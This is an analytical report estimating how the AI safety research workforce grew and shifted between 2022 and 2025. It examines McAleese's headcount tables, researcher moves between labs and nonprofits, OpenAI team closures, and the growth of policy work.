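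Some MATS graduates create jobs outside the labs. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and Timaeus, which works on interpretability. McAleese's 2025 count lists 19 technical FTEs at Apollo, about half its figure for Anthropic.

Even a fellow who joins a lab has not necessarily left another safety employer. A physics student who completes MATS and then joins Google DeepMind is new to the field, so no nonprofit or university safety group has lost a researcher. If the same student had first spent a year doing independent alignment research, McAleese's 2022 method might have counted that year under "Other", and the job at Google DeepMind would then be a move into a lab. Because roughly 30% of early MATS alumni work independently, counting independent researchers this way could greatly change the estimated flow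 into labs.

### Researchers who changed employer

Sam Bowman is the best-known example of a move from a university to a lab. Bowman went on leave from New York University in 2022 and began working mostly as the leader of a research group at Anthropic. Bowman continued to advise research at the university but stopped accepting new students, so the university may also have lost the researchers Bowman would have trained there.

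McAleese's 2025 dataset records the NYU group as having ended in 2024, and Bowman's current web page lists him as leading NYU's Alignment Research Group in 2022–24. But the group was still active in July 2026, when NYU (2026) announced that the group had joined a Microsoft programme for testing AI security, with a $25,000 gift. The announcement still named Bowman among the group's leaders, alongside the computer scientist He He. Bowman did move to Anthropic, but counting the whole group as lost to the company would exaggerate the shift.

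Nonprofits have lost people to the labs as well. Evan Hubinger, for instance, left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Anthropic.

Other well-known moves were from one lab to another. Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Carlini came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind. These moves did not change the labs' combined share of safety work. Some of the growth that Kidd described at Anthropic may have come from such moves, so adding up the growth of individual labs without subtracting other labs' losses could overstate the total.

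Researchers have also left the labs. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a departure from the institute, for family reasons, to start an alignment research nonprofit. That nonprofit, Resolution, was hiring by the summer of 2026, according to Reed (2026). Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit and later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours, but that wouldn't count as a move back because it isn't a research job. Other researchers have left for startups, including Tom McGrath, who went from Google DeepMind to co-found the interpretability company Goodfire.

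Farquhar and Shah say that many of their alumni, apparently people whom the team's members have advised, now work at the competing labs Anthropic and OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute. These cases show that people move in both directions, but not which direction is more common, because famous researchers get far more attention than junior ones when they change jobs.

### Why nobody has measured the net flow

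The change in the labs' headcount equals the people they hire from other safety employers, plus those they hire from outside the field, minus those who leave for other safety employers, minus those who leave the field altogether. Only the first and third of these belong in the net flow between labs and the rest of the field. McAleese's counts give only the total change, 35 FTEs, which either of these invented histories would produce:

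| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from other safety employers | 60 | 10 |
| Hired from outside the field | 0 | 60 |
| Left for other safety employers | 25 | 30 |
| Left the field | 0 | 5 |
| Change at the labs | +35 | +35 |
| Net flow into the labs | +35 | −20 |

In the first history, the labs take researchers from the rest of the field, while in the second they train newcomers and lose researchers to nonprofits, startups and governments. The numbers of researchers outside the labs don't show which history is correct, because those employers also hire newcomers and lose people who quit.

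Measuring the flow of researchers into frontier labs requires a list of named researchers with their employers at two dates. McAleese's counts don't provide one, because many of the entries only estimate how many people work at an organization. Clay has individual profiles, but only of fellows, and says the data could still be used to study which fellowships lead to jobs at which labs. The raw data contains personal information, so Clay shares it only on request. Kidd said that MATS was separately researching where each of its alumni worked. That would fill the largest gap in the fellowship data, but it would leave out everyone who entered the field another way.

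A complete list would still need rules for people like Bowman, who kept a university post while working mainly at a lab. The results would also depend on the dates chosen. Irving would count as moving from a lab to a government if 2022 were compared with 2025, but from a lab to a nonprofit if 2022 were compared with late 2026.

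## The case that technical safety work shrank

The best evidence that technical safety research shrank comes from OpenAI, where nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety left in 2024, according to a former employee. One of the oldest safety groups outside the labs also closed that year, and another put policy ahead of research. Policy organisations and the companies building more capable models were hiring quickly, so technical safety research may also have shrunk relative to both.

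### Departures from OpenAI

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024. Kokotajlo said that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that nearly half had left by August, leaving about 16. He thought those who left hadn't coordinated and were just "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products.

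Several of those who left were senior. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and at least seven other researchers followed. Headcounts don't account for seniority. Senior researchers choose projects and train newcomers, and the field was short of them, so fourteen new recruits would not have made up for these losses.

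The figures of 30 and 16 are estimates by one person, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI four months before the interview. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but gave no headcount. The starting figure agrees with McAleese's 2022 tables, which list 20 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs at OpenAI, although McAleese's range for the technical staff alone was 5 to 50. In 2025 McAleese listed 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs, a fall of 17% since 2022, compared with Kokotajlo's 47%. OpenAI may have hired replacements by then, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

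OpenAI recruited some safety researchers from elsewhere. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that Korbak had worked at Anthropic, that Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. OpenAI fired all three in the autumn of 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

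People who leave OpenAI don't necessarily leave the field. Leike now works on alignment at Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems until 2024, went to Thinking Machines, an AI startup, which is harder to count as a safety job. The field therefore lost fewer than 14 people through the 14 departures. Even a loss of 14 would equal only about 4% of the increase in McAleese's total, which rose by 327 technical FTEs between 2022 and 2025.

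### The teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI also closed several teams whose names suggested they worked on safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) gives the dates of three closures. It is disputed whether a fourth team, Preparedness, was closed.

| Team | Work | End | What happened to its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling far more capable AI | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; some researchers moved to other teams |
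| AGI Readiness | Advice on policy and preparation | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Early 2026 | Six or seven people changed teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | July 2026, denied by OpenAI | Work divided by subject; no known job losses |

Only the Superalignment and Preparedness teams were clearly technical. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a commentary, says Brundage told executives what they needed to do about AI policy, which McAleese would class as non-technical work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the company created Mission Alignment to promote its aim of making AI benefit everyone, although The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor. Closing Mission Alignment may have weakened OpenAI's commitment to its mission but probably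 had little effect on the amount of technical research.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson described the change as a routine reorganisation. The spokesperson said the team's former members were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say which teams they had joined. Outsiders can't check the claim about their work. However, Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, also said that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

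The size of a dissolved safety team doesn't show how many safety researchers were lost, because some members may continue the work elsewhere. Suppose a company dissolves a safety team of 20. Ten people continue the same research in other teams, four switch to product work, five join safety teams at other labs and one leaves AI altogether. The team has lost 20 people, but the company has lost 10 safety researchers and the field has lost 5. News reports usually give the first number, if they give one at all. Calculating the other two requires knowing what each person did next, which is hard to find out even inside the company. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a former employee describes details of OpenAI's safety procedures as "very siloed".

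The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both accounts describe roughly the same arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The two sides disagree about whether this still amounts to a team, but neither account includes the number of researchers before and after, so the dispute does not show whether the work shrank.

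The same month, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and less able to delay a product. Both arguments concern the influence of safety researchers, not their number, and the merger could change either one without changing the other.

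Reorganisation can also reduce resources that a headcount doesn't measure, such as computing power. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. If that promise lapsed when the team closed, the researchers who moved elsewhere may have been able to run far fewer experiments. This possible loss of computing power is a stronger reason to worry about the closure than the number of people on the team.

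Safety leaders continued to leave OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. These exits may affect how OpenAI handles its models, but they came too late to explain any decline between 2022 and 2025.

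### Oxford and Berkeley

Two of the field's oldest groups outside the labs also gave up much or all of their technical work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford helped establish AI safety as an academic subject, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had worked on alignment since about 2003.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024 after losing staff for years. In its closing statement, FHI blames "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls a peak of around 40 staff just before the pandemic, including philosophers and biosecurity researchers as well as people working on AI. The largest team worked on AI governance. McAleese's 2022 estimate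 of 10 technical safety FTEs is consistent with that mix of staff and with FHI having already shrunk from its peak.

The institute did not close for lack of money. Open Philanthropy, its most important funder, gave it £13.3 million in 2018, and according to Sandberg much of that went unspent because of the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and its later freezes. Some of the institute's work also continued. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had 40 FTEs in 2025 according to McAleese, as many people as FHI had at its peak. Owain Evans, a former FHI researcher, now runs a small technical group called Truthful AI. Sandberg says the departures started several new nonprofits but severely reduced the institute. The closure reduced the number of institutes, but it may have had little effect on the number of people in the field.

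MIRI had more doubts about the research itself. It wrote in December 2020 that the engineering-heavy programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and it spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Its new strategy put policy and communications ahead of research (MIRI, 2024). MIRI thought technical work was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, while the public reaction to ChatGPT had made an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI seem less hopeless. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and lab leaders better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

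MIRI's technical work declined somewhat more gradually than McAleese's 2025 tables suggest, which end it in 2024. MIRI (2024) says in its end-of-year update that it began to reduce alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, before McAleese's first count. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the institute was still supporting several technical programmes. In December, a member of its communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), said MIRI was doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". The same reply mentions a new Technical Governance Team, which doesn't fit easily into either of McAleese's tables.

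FHI and MIRI together account for 20 lost FTEs. Adding Kokotajlo's 14 gives 34, about a tenth of the growth in McAleese's technical total, even assuming that nobody who left any of the three organizations did technical safety work again. The AI Security Institute alone had 50 technical FTEs, more than all these losses combined.

However, agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent reasons and makes decisions, did shrink. MIRI was the main home of this research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active organisations in the category, with a total of 8 FTEs, compared with 10 for MIRI. A commenter on MIRI's strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to the alignment problem, and worried about a push towards policy work and existing research programmes. Someone in that part of the field could reasonably say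 that technical safety research was shrinking while evaluations and interpretability were growing fast. If alignment needs a new theory, the loss may matter more than its size suggests.

### The growth of policy work

McAleese counted 86 non-technical FTEs in 2022, with a range of 41 to 203, and 500 in 2025. The growth rate was

(500 / 86)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.80,

or 80% a year, against 30% for technical work. Technical researchers made up 76% of the field in the first count and 55% in the second. If these figures are right, people who noticed AI safety turning towards policy were noticing something real. But the technical total more than doubled over the same three years. Its share of the field fell because policy work grew faster.

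Some of the faster growth comes from what McAleese included. The published 2025 table has 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, slightly fewer than the revised total of 500 at 49. Matching it against the 2022 table gives this breakdown:

| Non-technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve organisations in both tables | 76 | 166 |
| "Other" | 10 | – |
| Work that began in 2023 or later | – | 195 |
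| Older organisations missing from the 2022 table | – | 128 |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The twelve organisations in both tables grew by a factor of 2.2, the same growth as in the technical total. The rest of the increase came from organisations that McAleese hadn't listed before. Many were new, including the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and Pause AI, a campaign group with 20. These are real growth, at least where their staff came from outside the field. But the 128 FTEs in the fourth row belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

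If those older organisations had been as large in 2022 as they were in 2025, the non-technical total for 2022 would have been 214 instead of 86. Non-technical work would then have made up 44% of the field in 2022, almost the same as the 45% in 2025. That assumption is extreme, since some of the organisations must have grown. McAleese also missed technical groups in 2022, and counting them would lower the non-technical share. The true share in 2022 was probably between 24% and 44%, so the shift towards policy was probably real but smaller than it appears from the two totals.

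Another complaint is that McAleese counted policy organisations too generously. A reader commenting on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* argued for about 55 non-technical researchers, when the post gave 93. The reader pointed out that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, doesn't focus on AI safety, and that two other organisations had no full-time researchers. McAleese removed those two and cut several more entries, but kept the think tank at 10 because it published so much. McAleese also raised the governance entries for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each, which helps explain why the total fell only to 86.

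The 2025 table appears to use a looser standard. After the complaints in 2022, McAleese reduced the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence to 4 FTEs, but the 2025 table lists 25. The staff member who thought that only a quarter of the centre's work was relevant expected similar overcounting at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at the centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute would remove about 41 FTEs. The European AI Office is also a doubtful case because it enforces a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk.

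These objections affect the growth rate in opposite directions. Starting from 55 instead of 86 would make policy work grow ninefold by 2025, while trimming the 2025 table would slow the growth. For non-technical work to have kept its 24% share, its true 2025 total would have to be

604 × 86 / 277 ≈ 188,

which means that McAleese's 500 would be too high by a factor of 2.7. Overcounting a few broad institutes can't explain that much. Starting from the top of McAleese's 2022 range would come much closer, because 203 non-technical FTEs would already have been 42% of the field.

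McAleese also cites Google Scholar, where researchers label their own profiles by subject. The number using the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. This count doesn't depend on McAleese's list of organisations, but it includes anyone who studies AI governance, whether or not they care about severe risks, and some of these researchers may have been doing the same work under another label in 2022.

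One reader of the 2025 count concluded the opposite, that governance was growing more slowly than technical work even in the last three years. McAleese's graphs make that easy to believe because they show every organisation with its 2025 staff from the year it began, so they don't show policy work that grew inside existing organisations. On that method, the published table implies 294 non-technical FTEs in 2022, more than three times the number McAleese counted at the time.

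### Growth compared with capabilities

Safety research may also have grown more slowly than capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put capabilities growth at 30–40% a year. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

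These figures imply quite different rates. Tripling in four years is 32% a year, and doubling every two years is 41%. OpenAI's growth over four years was

(3,000 / 300)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.78,

or 78% a year. But OpenAI also hired salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so its workforce is a poor measure of the number of people improving its models. Papers are closer to research, though many of them do nothing to advance the most capable systems. The definition matters a lot. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had put the number of capabilities researchers above 100,000 in 2022, while McAleese thought the figure was far lower, because McAleese included only people who push the state of the art forward.

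The comparison also depends on whether one uses the commenter's 21% for safety or the 30% that the two counts give. If safety grew by 30% a year and capabilities by 40%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by a fifth in three years:

(1.30 / 1.40)³ ≈ 0.80.

If capabilities research had a growth rate of 30%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would stay the same. With growth rates of 21% for safety and 40% for capabilities, it would fall by about 35%. So safety work probably shrank relative to capabilities work if capabilities grew at the upper end of the commenter's range, but nobody has counted capabilities researchers carefully enough to be sure.

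OpenAI is the clearest case of relative decline. McAleese estimates that its technical safety staff fell from 20 FTEs in 2022 to 15 in 2025. If OpenAI's workforce grew steadily, it had about 530 employees in 2022, so the safety share would have fallen from nearly 4% to 0.5%. The roughly 200 safety staff reported at OpenAI in 2026 would be a much larger share, though that count is probably based on a wider definition. McAleese's estimate of technical safety staff at Anthropic rose by a factor of 2.7, but the company's total staff more than tripled, so the safety share probably fell there too.

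Whether the ratio matters depends on how one thinks safety research helps. If each new model brings new problems to study before its release, a safety field that grows more slowly than the capabilities field will fall further behind. But every lab can use the same method for supervising a model, however many engineers built the model, and finding that method may take a fixed amount of work. McAleese, who leans towards the second view, compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. The figures came from ChatGPT, and McAleese used them only to show that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. Another commenter replied that having too few researchers would be much worse than having too many. By McAleese's comparison, a field of 604 was still several times too small in 2025,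 even though it had more than doubled.

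## How much of the headcount growth is wider coverage

McAleese's total of 277 technical FTEs in 2022 comes from a list of 21 organisations, while the 2025 total of 604 comes from a list with 66 that were still active. An organisation that appears only in the second list may have been founded after 2022, or it may have existed in 2022 and McAleese missed it. Matching the two tables row by row shows how many FTEs belong to each group, but not how large the overlooked organisations were in 2022, because nobody recorded that.

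### The two tables matched

The table below compares the rows in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* with those in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI | 55 | 85 | +30 |
| The 18 other organisations named in 2022 | 142 | 138 | −4 |
| *All organisations named in 2022* | *197* | *223* | *+26* |
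| Organisations founded in 2023–2025 | – | 238 | +238 |
| Older organisations missing from the 2022 table | – | 143 | +143 |
| "Other" | 80 | – | −80 |
| Total | 277 | 604 | +327 |

Four of the 18 other organisations have no FTEs in 2025. McAleese marks three of them as closed, and the fourth, the startup Encultured AI, has no row in the 2025 table. A few matches between the two tables require judgement. The 2025 table gives 2023 as the founding year of ACS, a research group in Prague, but the 2022 table lists it with 2 FTEs, so it belongs with the older organisations.

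Excluding "Other", the named organisations gained 407 FTEs. Of that gain, 58% came from new organisations, 35% from older ones that McAleese had missed, and only 6% from those already in the 2022 table. Wider coverage therefore explains at most about a third of the gain, and less if the missed organisations grew after 2022.

The small gain at organisations already in the 2022 table depends on one doubtful entry. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs weekend research competitions and fellowships, rises from 4 FTEs to 30, the largest increase outside the labs. But in a November 2025 fundraising post, it said it had about four full-time staff. The higher number may come from its earlier funding request, which budgeted for 8 FTEs of staff and aimed to support at least 30 fellows at a time in programmes designed for remote, part-time work. If McAleese's 30 includes those fellows, it counts part-time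 trainees as full-time researchers.

If Apart Research is counted at 4 FTEs in both years, the organisations in the 2022 table total 197 FTEs in both 2022 and 2025. The labs among them gain 30, while the others fall from 142 to 112. The 2025 entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI may be wrong in the opposite direction, since McAleese lists 10 FTEs and a researcher there put the figure at about 18. Either way, the older organisations outside the labs did not grow much as a group, and nearly all the measured growth outside the labs comes from organisations that McAleese hadn't listed before.

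### New organisations and overlooked ones

The 238 FTEs at new organisations are the strongest evidence of growth, because McAleese could not have missed these employers in 2022. Five of the 29 new organisations account for 60% of these FTEs: the AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the interpretability nonprofit Transluce.

A new employer doesn't always mean a new researcher, though. A footnote to the 2022 table gives Marius Hobbhahn as an example of the graduate students counted under "Other", and he later moved to another part of the count by co-founding Apollo Research. Meta's safety team, which McAleese dates to 2025, may not be entirely new either. An early version of the 2022 table had rows for Meta and for Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group besides DeepMind, but McAleese deleted both for lack of information. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in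 2023, so some of DeepMind's increase from 20 FTEs to 30 may also be people the 2022 count left out.

The 143 FTEs at older, overlooked organisations are harder to interpret. University research groups account for 71 of them. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20, David Bau's interpretability group with 12, and the groups of Sharon Li at Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang at Peking University with 10 each. McAleese's 2022 search relied partly on the Alignment Forum, where many machine learning academics never post. These groups probably appear in the 2025 table in large part because the search was broader.

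Most of the rest belongs to organisations closer to the AI safety community, such as MATS and Constellation, some of whose people may have been counted under "Other" in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has also partly changed category. It had 4 FTEs in the non-technical table in 2022, and in 2025 it has 20 there and 5 in the technical table.

### What the growth factor becomes

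One way to correct the published growth factor of 2.18 for wider coverage is to assume that the overlooked organisations were already as large in 2022 as they were in 2025. If "Other" is left out to avoid counting their members twice, the 2022 total becomes 197 + 143 = 340, and the field grew by a factor of

604 / 340 ≈ 1.78.

If nobody in "Other" belonged to those organisations, all 80 should go back into the 2022 total, which raises it to 420 and reduces the factor to 1.44.

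| Treatment of the two counts | 2022 | 2025 | Factor | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 277 | 604 | 2.18 | 30% |
| Overlooked organisations added to 2022, "Other" left out | 340 | 604 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Overlooked organisations added to 2022, "Other" kept in 2022 only | 420 | 604 | 1.44 | 13% |
| Overlooked organisations added to 2022, "Other" kept in both years | 420 | 684 | 1.63 | 18% |

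The factor of 1.44 is too low because it includes independent researchers in 2022 but leaves out nearly all of them in 2025, as if they had quit. For instance, John Wentworth was the most prolific author in McAleese's 2022 analysis of the Alignment Forum and an example of the independents in "Other", but he has no row in the 2025 table. Steven Byrnes does have a row, counted as one FTE. The last line of the table above assumes there were still 80 independents in 2025, which raises the factor to 1.63. The factor would be higher if their number grew.

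Assuming that the overlooked organisations didn't grow at all may seem too strict. McAleese lists seven of them, with a combined 47 FTEs in 2025, as founded in 2022, so some may have been only a few months old at the first count. If those seven had no staff yet and the rest were already at their 2025 size, the growth factor without "Other" would be 2.06.

However, the organisations McAleese did list in 2022 give the assumption some support. Excluding Apart Research, 13 of those outside the labs were still active in 2025, and together they had 108 FTEs in both years. Some grew, such as David Krueger's group, which went from 7 to 15 FTEs, while others shrank by the same total. If the overlooked organisations followed the same pattern, using their 2025 size for 2022 would be about right.

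A middle assumption is that the overlooked organisations had half their 2025 size in 2022, or about 72 FTEs. The field then grew by a factor of 2.2 if "Other" is excluded from both years and 2.0 if it is included in both. These factors are close to the published one because the effects of wider coverage and of dropping the independents roughly cancel. The factor of 2.8 from removing independents and host organisations is probably too high because it doesn't account for the overlooked organisations.

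Kidd, who supplied some of McAleese's data, gives a similar growth rate in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), writing that "deployed research talent" is growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, which would be 1.95 over three years. The post doesn't explain how Kidd measured this or say whether it refers to the whole field, so it only weakly supports a factor of about two.

### Programme staff and clerical errors

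The headcount also depends on who counts as a researcher. Kidd's post lists MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety, Apart Research and PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary research programme, as field-building organisations. They mainly train researchers, house them or put them in touch with each other. McAleese's technical table includes 83 FTEs at these five organisations, or 14% of the field.

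Some of their staff do research, and their fellows certainly do, but the table doesn't show which of them make up the 83. A critic replying to Kidd's post wrote that almost nobody on the MATS staff was a great researcher or even attempted the kind of work the programme tries to cultivate. Kidd's brief reply didn't address that point. If McAleese's 20 FTEs at MATS are programme managers and other support staff, they don't belong in a count of technical researchers, and if they are fellows, they are temporary trainees.

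Hilton used the same 2022 table in an estimate for 80,000 Hours, but left out people who were still building up their skills and estimated complementary roles, such as support staff, separately. The estimate for complementary roles had a mean of 770 FTEs and a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357, which is too wide for the number to be much use. But keeping these roles separate at least prevents a new training programme from looking like a new research team.

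Removing the five field-building organisations from both counts leaves 273 FTEs in 2022 and 521 in 2025, which reduces the published growth factor from 2.2 to 1.9. The adjusted factors stay at about 1.8 and 1.4, because three of the five were among the overlooked organisations and so drop out of the adjusted 2022 total as well. Misclassified programme staff therefore inflate estimates of the field's size more than estimates of its growth.

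Some other errors are clerical. The first version of the 2025 table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from volunteers at its competitions, McAleese said the duplication was a mistake and removed one row. The remaining row now lists 30. The corrected table still lists a total of 645 FTEs, although its rows add up to 629. The total in McAleese's text is correct.

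McAleese also revised the 2022 figures in response to comments, adding the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and the groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon. GoodAI, with 10 FTEs, moved from the non-technical table to the technical one. These changes added 20 FTEs to the technical table, a tenth of all those at named organisations. A commenter also found serious gaps in AI Watch, the database behind one of Hilton's estimates. It lacked Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and Apart Research, among others, as well as several researchers who were mentors at MATS.

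### Why the historical curve is not a measurement

The graphs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimate the size of the field in every year since 2010 by using each organisation's 2025 staff for every year since its founding. The curve therefore changes only when an organisation is founded or closes.

Adding up the rows by founding date gives 56 FTEs for 2015 and 108 for 2016, so the field seems to nearly double. The whole increase comes from five rows dated 2016, including OpenAI and Krueger's group with 15 FTEs each. In the 2022 post, McAleese described the founding years for Krueger's group and two other academic groups as rough guesses.

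The same calculation gives 386 FTEs for 2022, far above the 277 that McAleese counted that year. New organisations then add 243, including the Prague group under its mistaken founding date, and closures remove 25:

386 + 243 − 25 = 604.

The curve therefore implies growth by a factor of only 1.56 between 2022 and 2025. This doesn't confirm the lower adjusted estimates above, because the method assumes that the older organisations didn't grow. The method also leaves out the decline in McAleese's own counts for OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

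McAleese also seems not to have updated the data for the 2022 post's straight-line model after revising the main count. The model's table still lists 30 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 15 at MIRI, while the main table lists 25 and 10. It also uses the original 50 for the Alignment Forum instead of the later 80 for "Other". Its rows add up to 237, not 277. That explains most of why the fitted curve ran below the 2022 count and why the 2025 count seemed to exceed the forecast by so much.

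Neither curve can show whether growth sped up or slowed down after ChatGPT appeared, or in any other year. That would require staff figures for the same organisations at several dates, and McAleese's counts cover only two dates.

### How many researchers the count may still miss

One reader of the 2025 post noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the new graph showed more than 100 for that year. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been working in the field for years. If the same thing happened again, the true 2025 number would be 50–100% higher than reported, or between about 900 and 1,200.

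McAleese called this a good observation and gave two possible reasons for the higher figures. The new dataset included more organisations, and the new model counted each one at its present size from the year it was founded.

The second reason explains almost all of the change for 2016. Applying the old straight-line method to either table gives about 25 researchers for that year. Nearly all the extra organisations in the new table were founded in 2016 or later, so they add little or nothing to the 2016 figure. The jump from fewer than 50 to more than 100 is therefore very weak evidence of how many people McAleese overlooked.

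The overlooked organisations are better evidence. If they were already at full size in 2022, McAleese missed 143 FTEs on top of the 277 counted, an undercount of 52%. If they were half that size, the undercount was 26%. The reader's lower figure of 50% is possible for 2025, but only if these organisations were at or near full size in 2022 and the second search was no more complete than the first. McAleese searched more widely the second time, so the remaining undercount at organisations of this kind is probably smaller.

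Todd believes, from knowing the organisations in the field, that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. That is higher than McAleese's technical total, though Todd doesn't say how many of these people do technical research. Todd also says that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but that they have not been published.

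An undercount affects the estimate of growth less than the estimate of size. If the true totals were one and a half times McAleese's counts in both years, they would be about 416 and 906, and the growth factor would still be 2.18. The factor changes only if the share of people missed differed between the two years. The better search in 2025 probably reduced that share, which makes growth look too fast. But in a 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that AI safety work in academia had grown faster than the staff of new organisations linked to effective altruism. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* describes the trend in academic work as even more important than its present level. If academic safety work did grow faster than the listed organisations, a count that leaves out most academics would make growth look too slow.

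## How many safety researchers the frontier labs employ

By McAleese's counts, frontier labs employed 55 of 277 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 90 of 604 in 2025, so their share fell from 20% to 15%. That result depends on three estimates for 2022 and four for 2025. If the 2025 estimates were a few dozen people higher in total, the share would have risen.

| Technical FTEs | 2022 | Range for 2022 | 2025 |
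|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
| Meta | – | – | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 15–150 | 90 |

Some readers thought the 2025 figures were too low. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers. McAleese replied that the estimates relied partly on the labs' research agendas and published work. That method misses people whose work a company does not disclose.

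### How many researchers would reverse the result

Employers outside the labs had 222 technical FTEs in 2022 and 514 in 2025. To keep their share, the labs had to grow by the same factor, which would have taken them to

55 × 514 / 222 ≈ 127.

The lab share therefore rose if the labs employed more than about 127 technical safety researchers in 2025. McAleese's total of 90 is 37 short of that, or about nine people per lab.

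This break-even point assumes that the 2022 figure is right. If the labs had 15 researchers in 2022, the bottom of McAleese's range, they needed 35 in 2025 to keep their share, and McAleese's 90 would mean that the share rose from 6% to 15%. If they had 150, the top of the range, they needed about 347. With the 2025 figure held at 90, the share rose if the labs had fewer than 39 researchers in 2022, which would mean that the 2022 figure was too high by 17 people across three companies.

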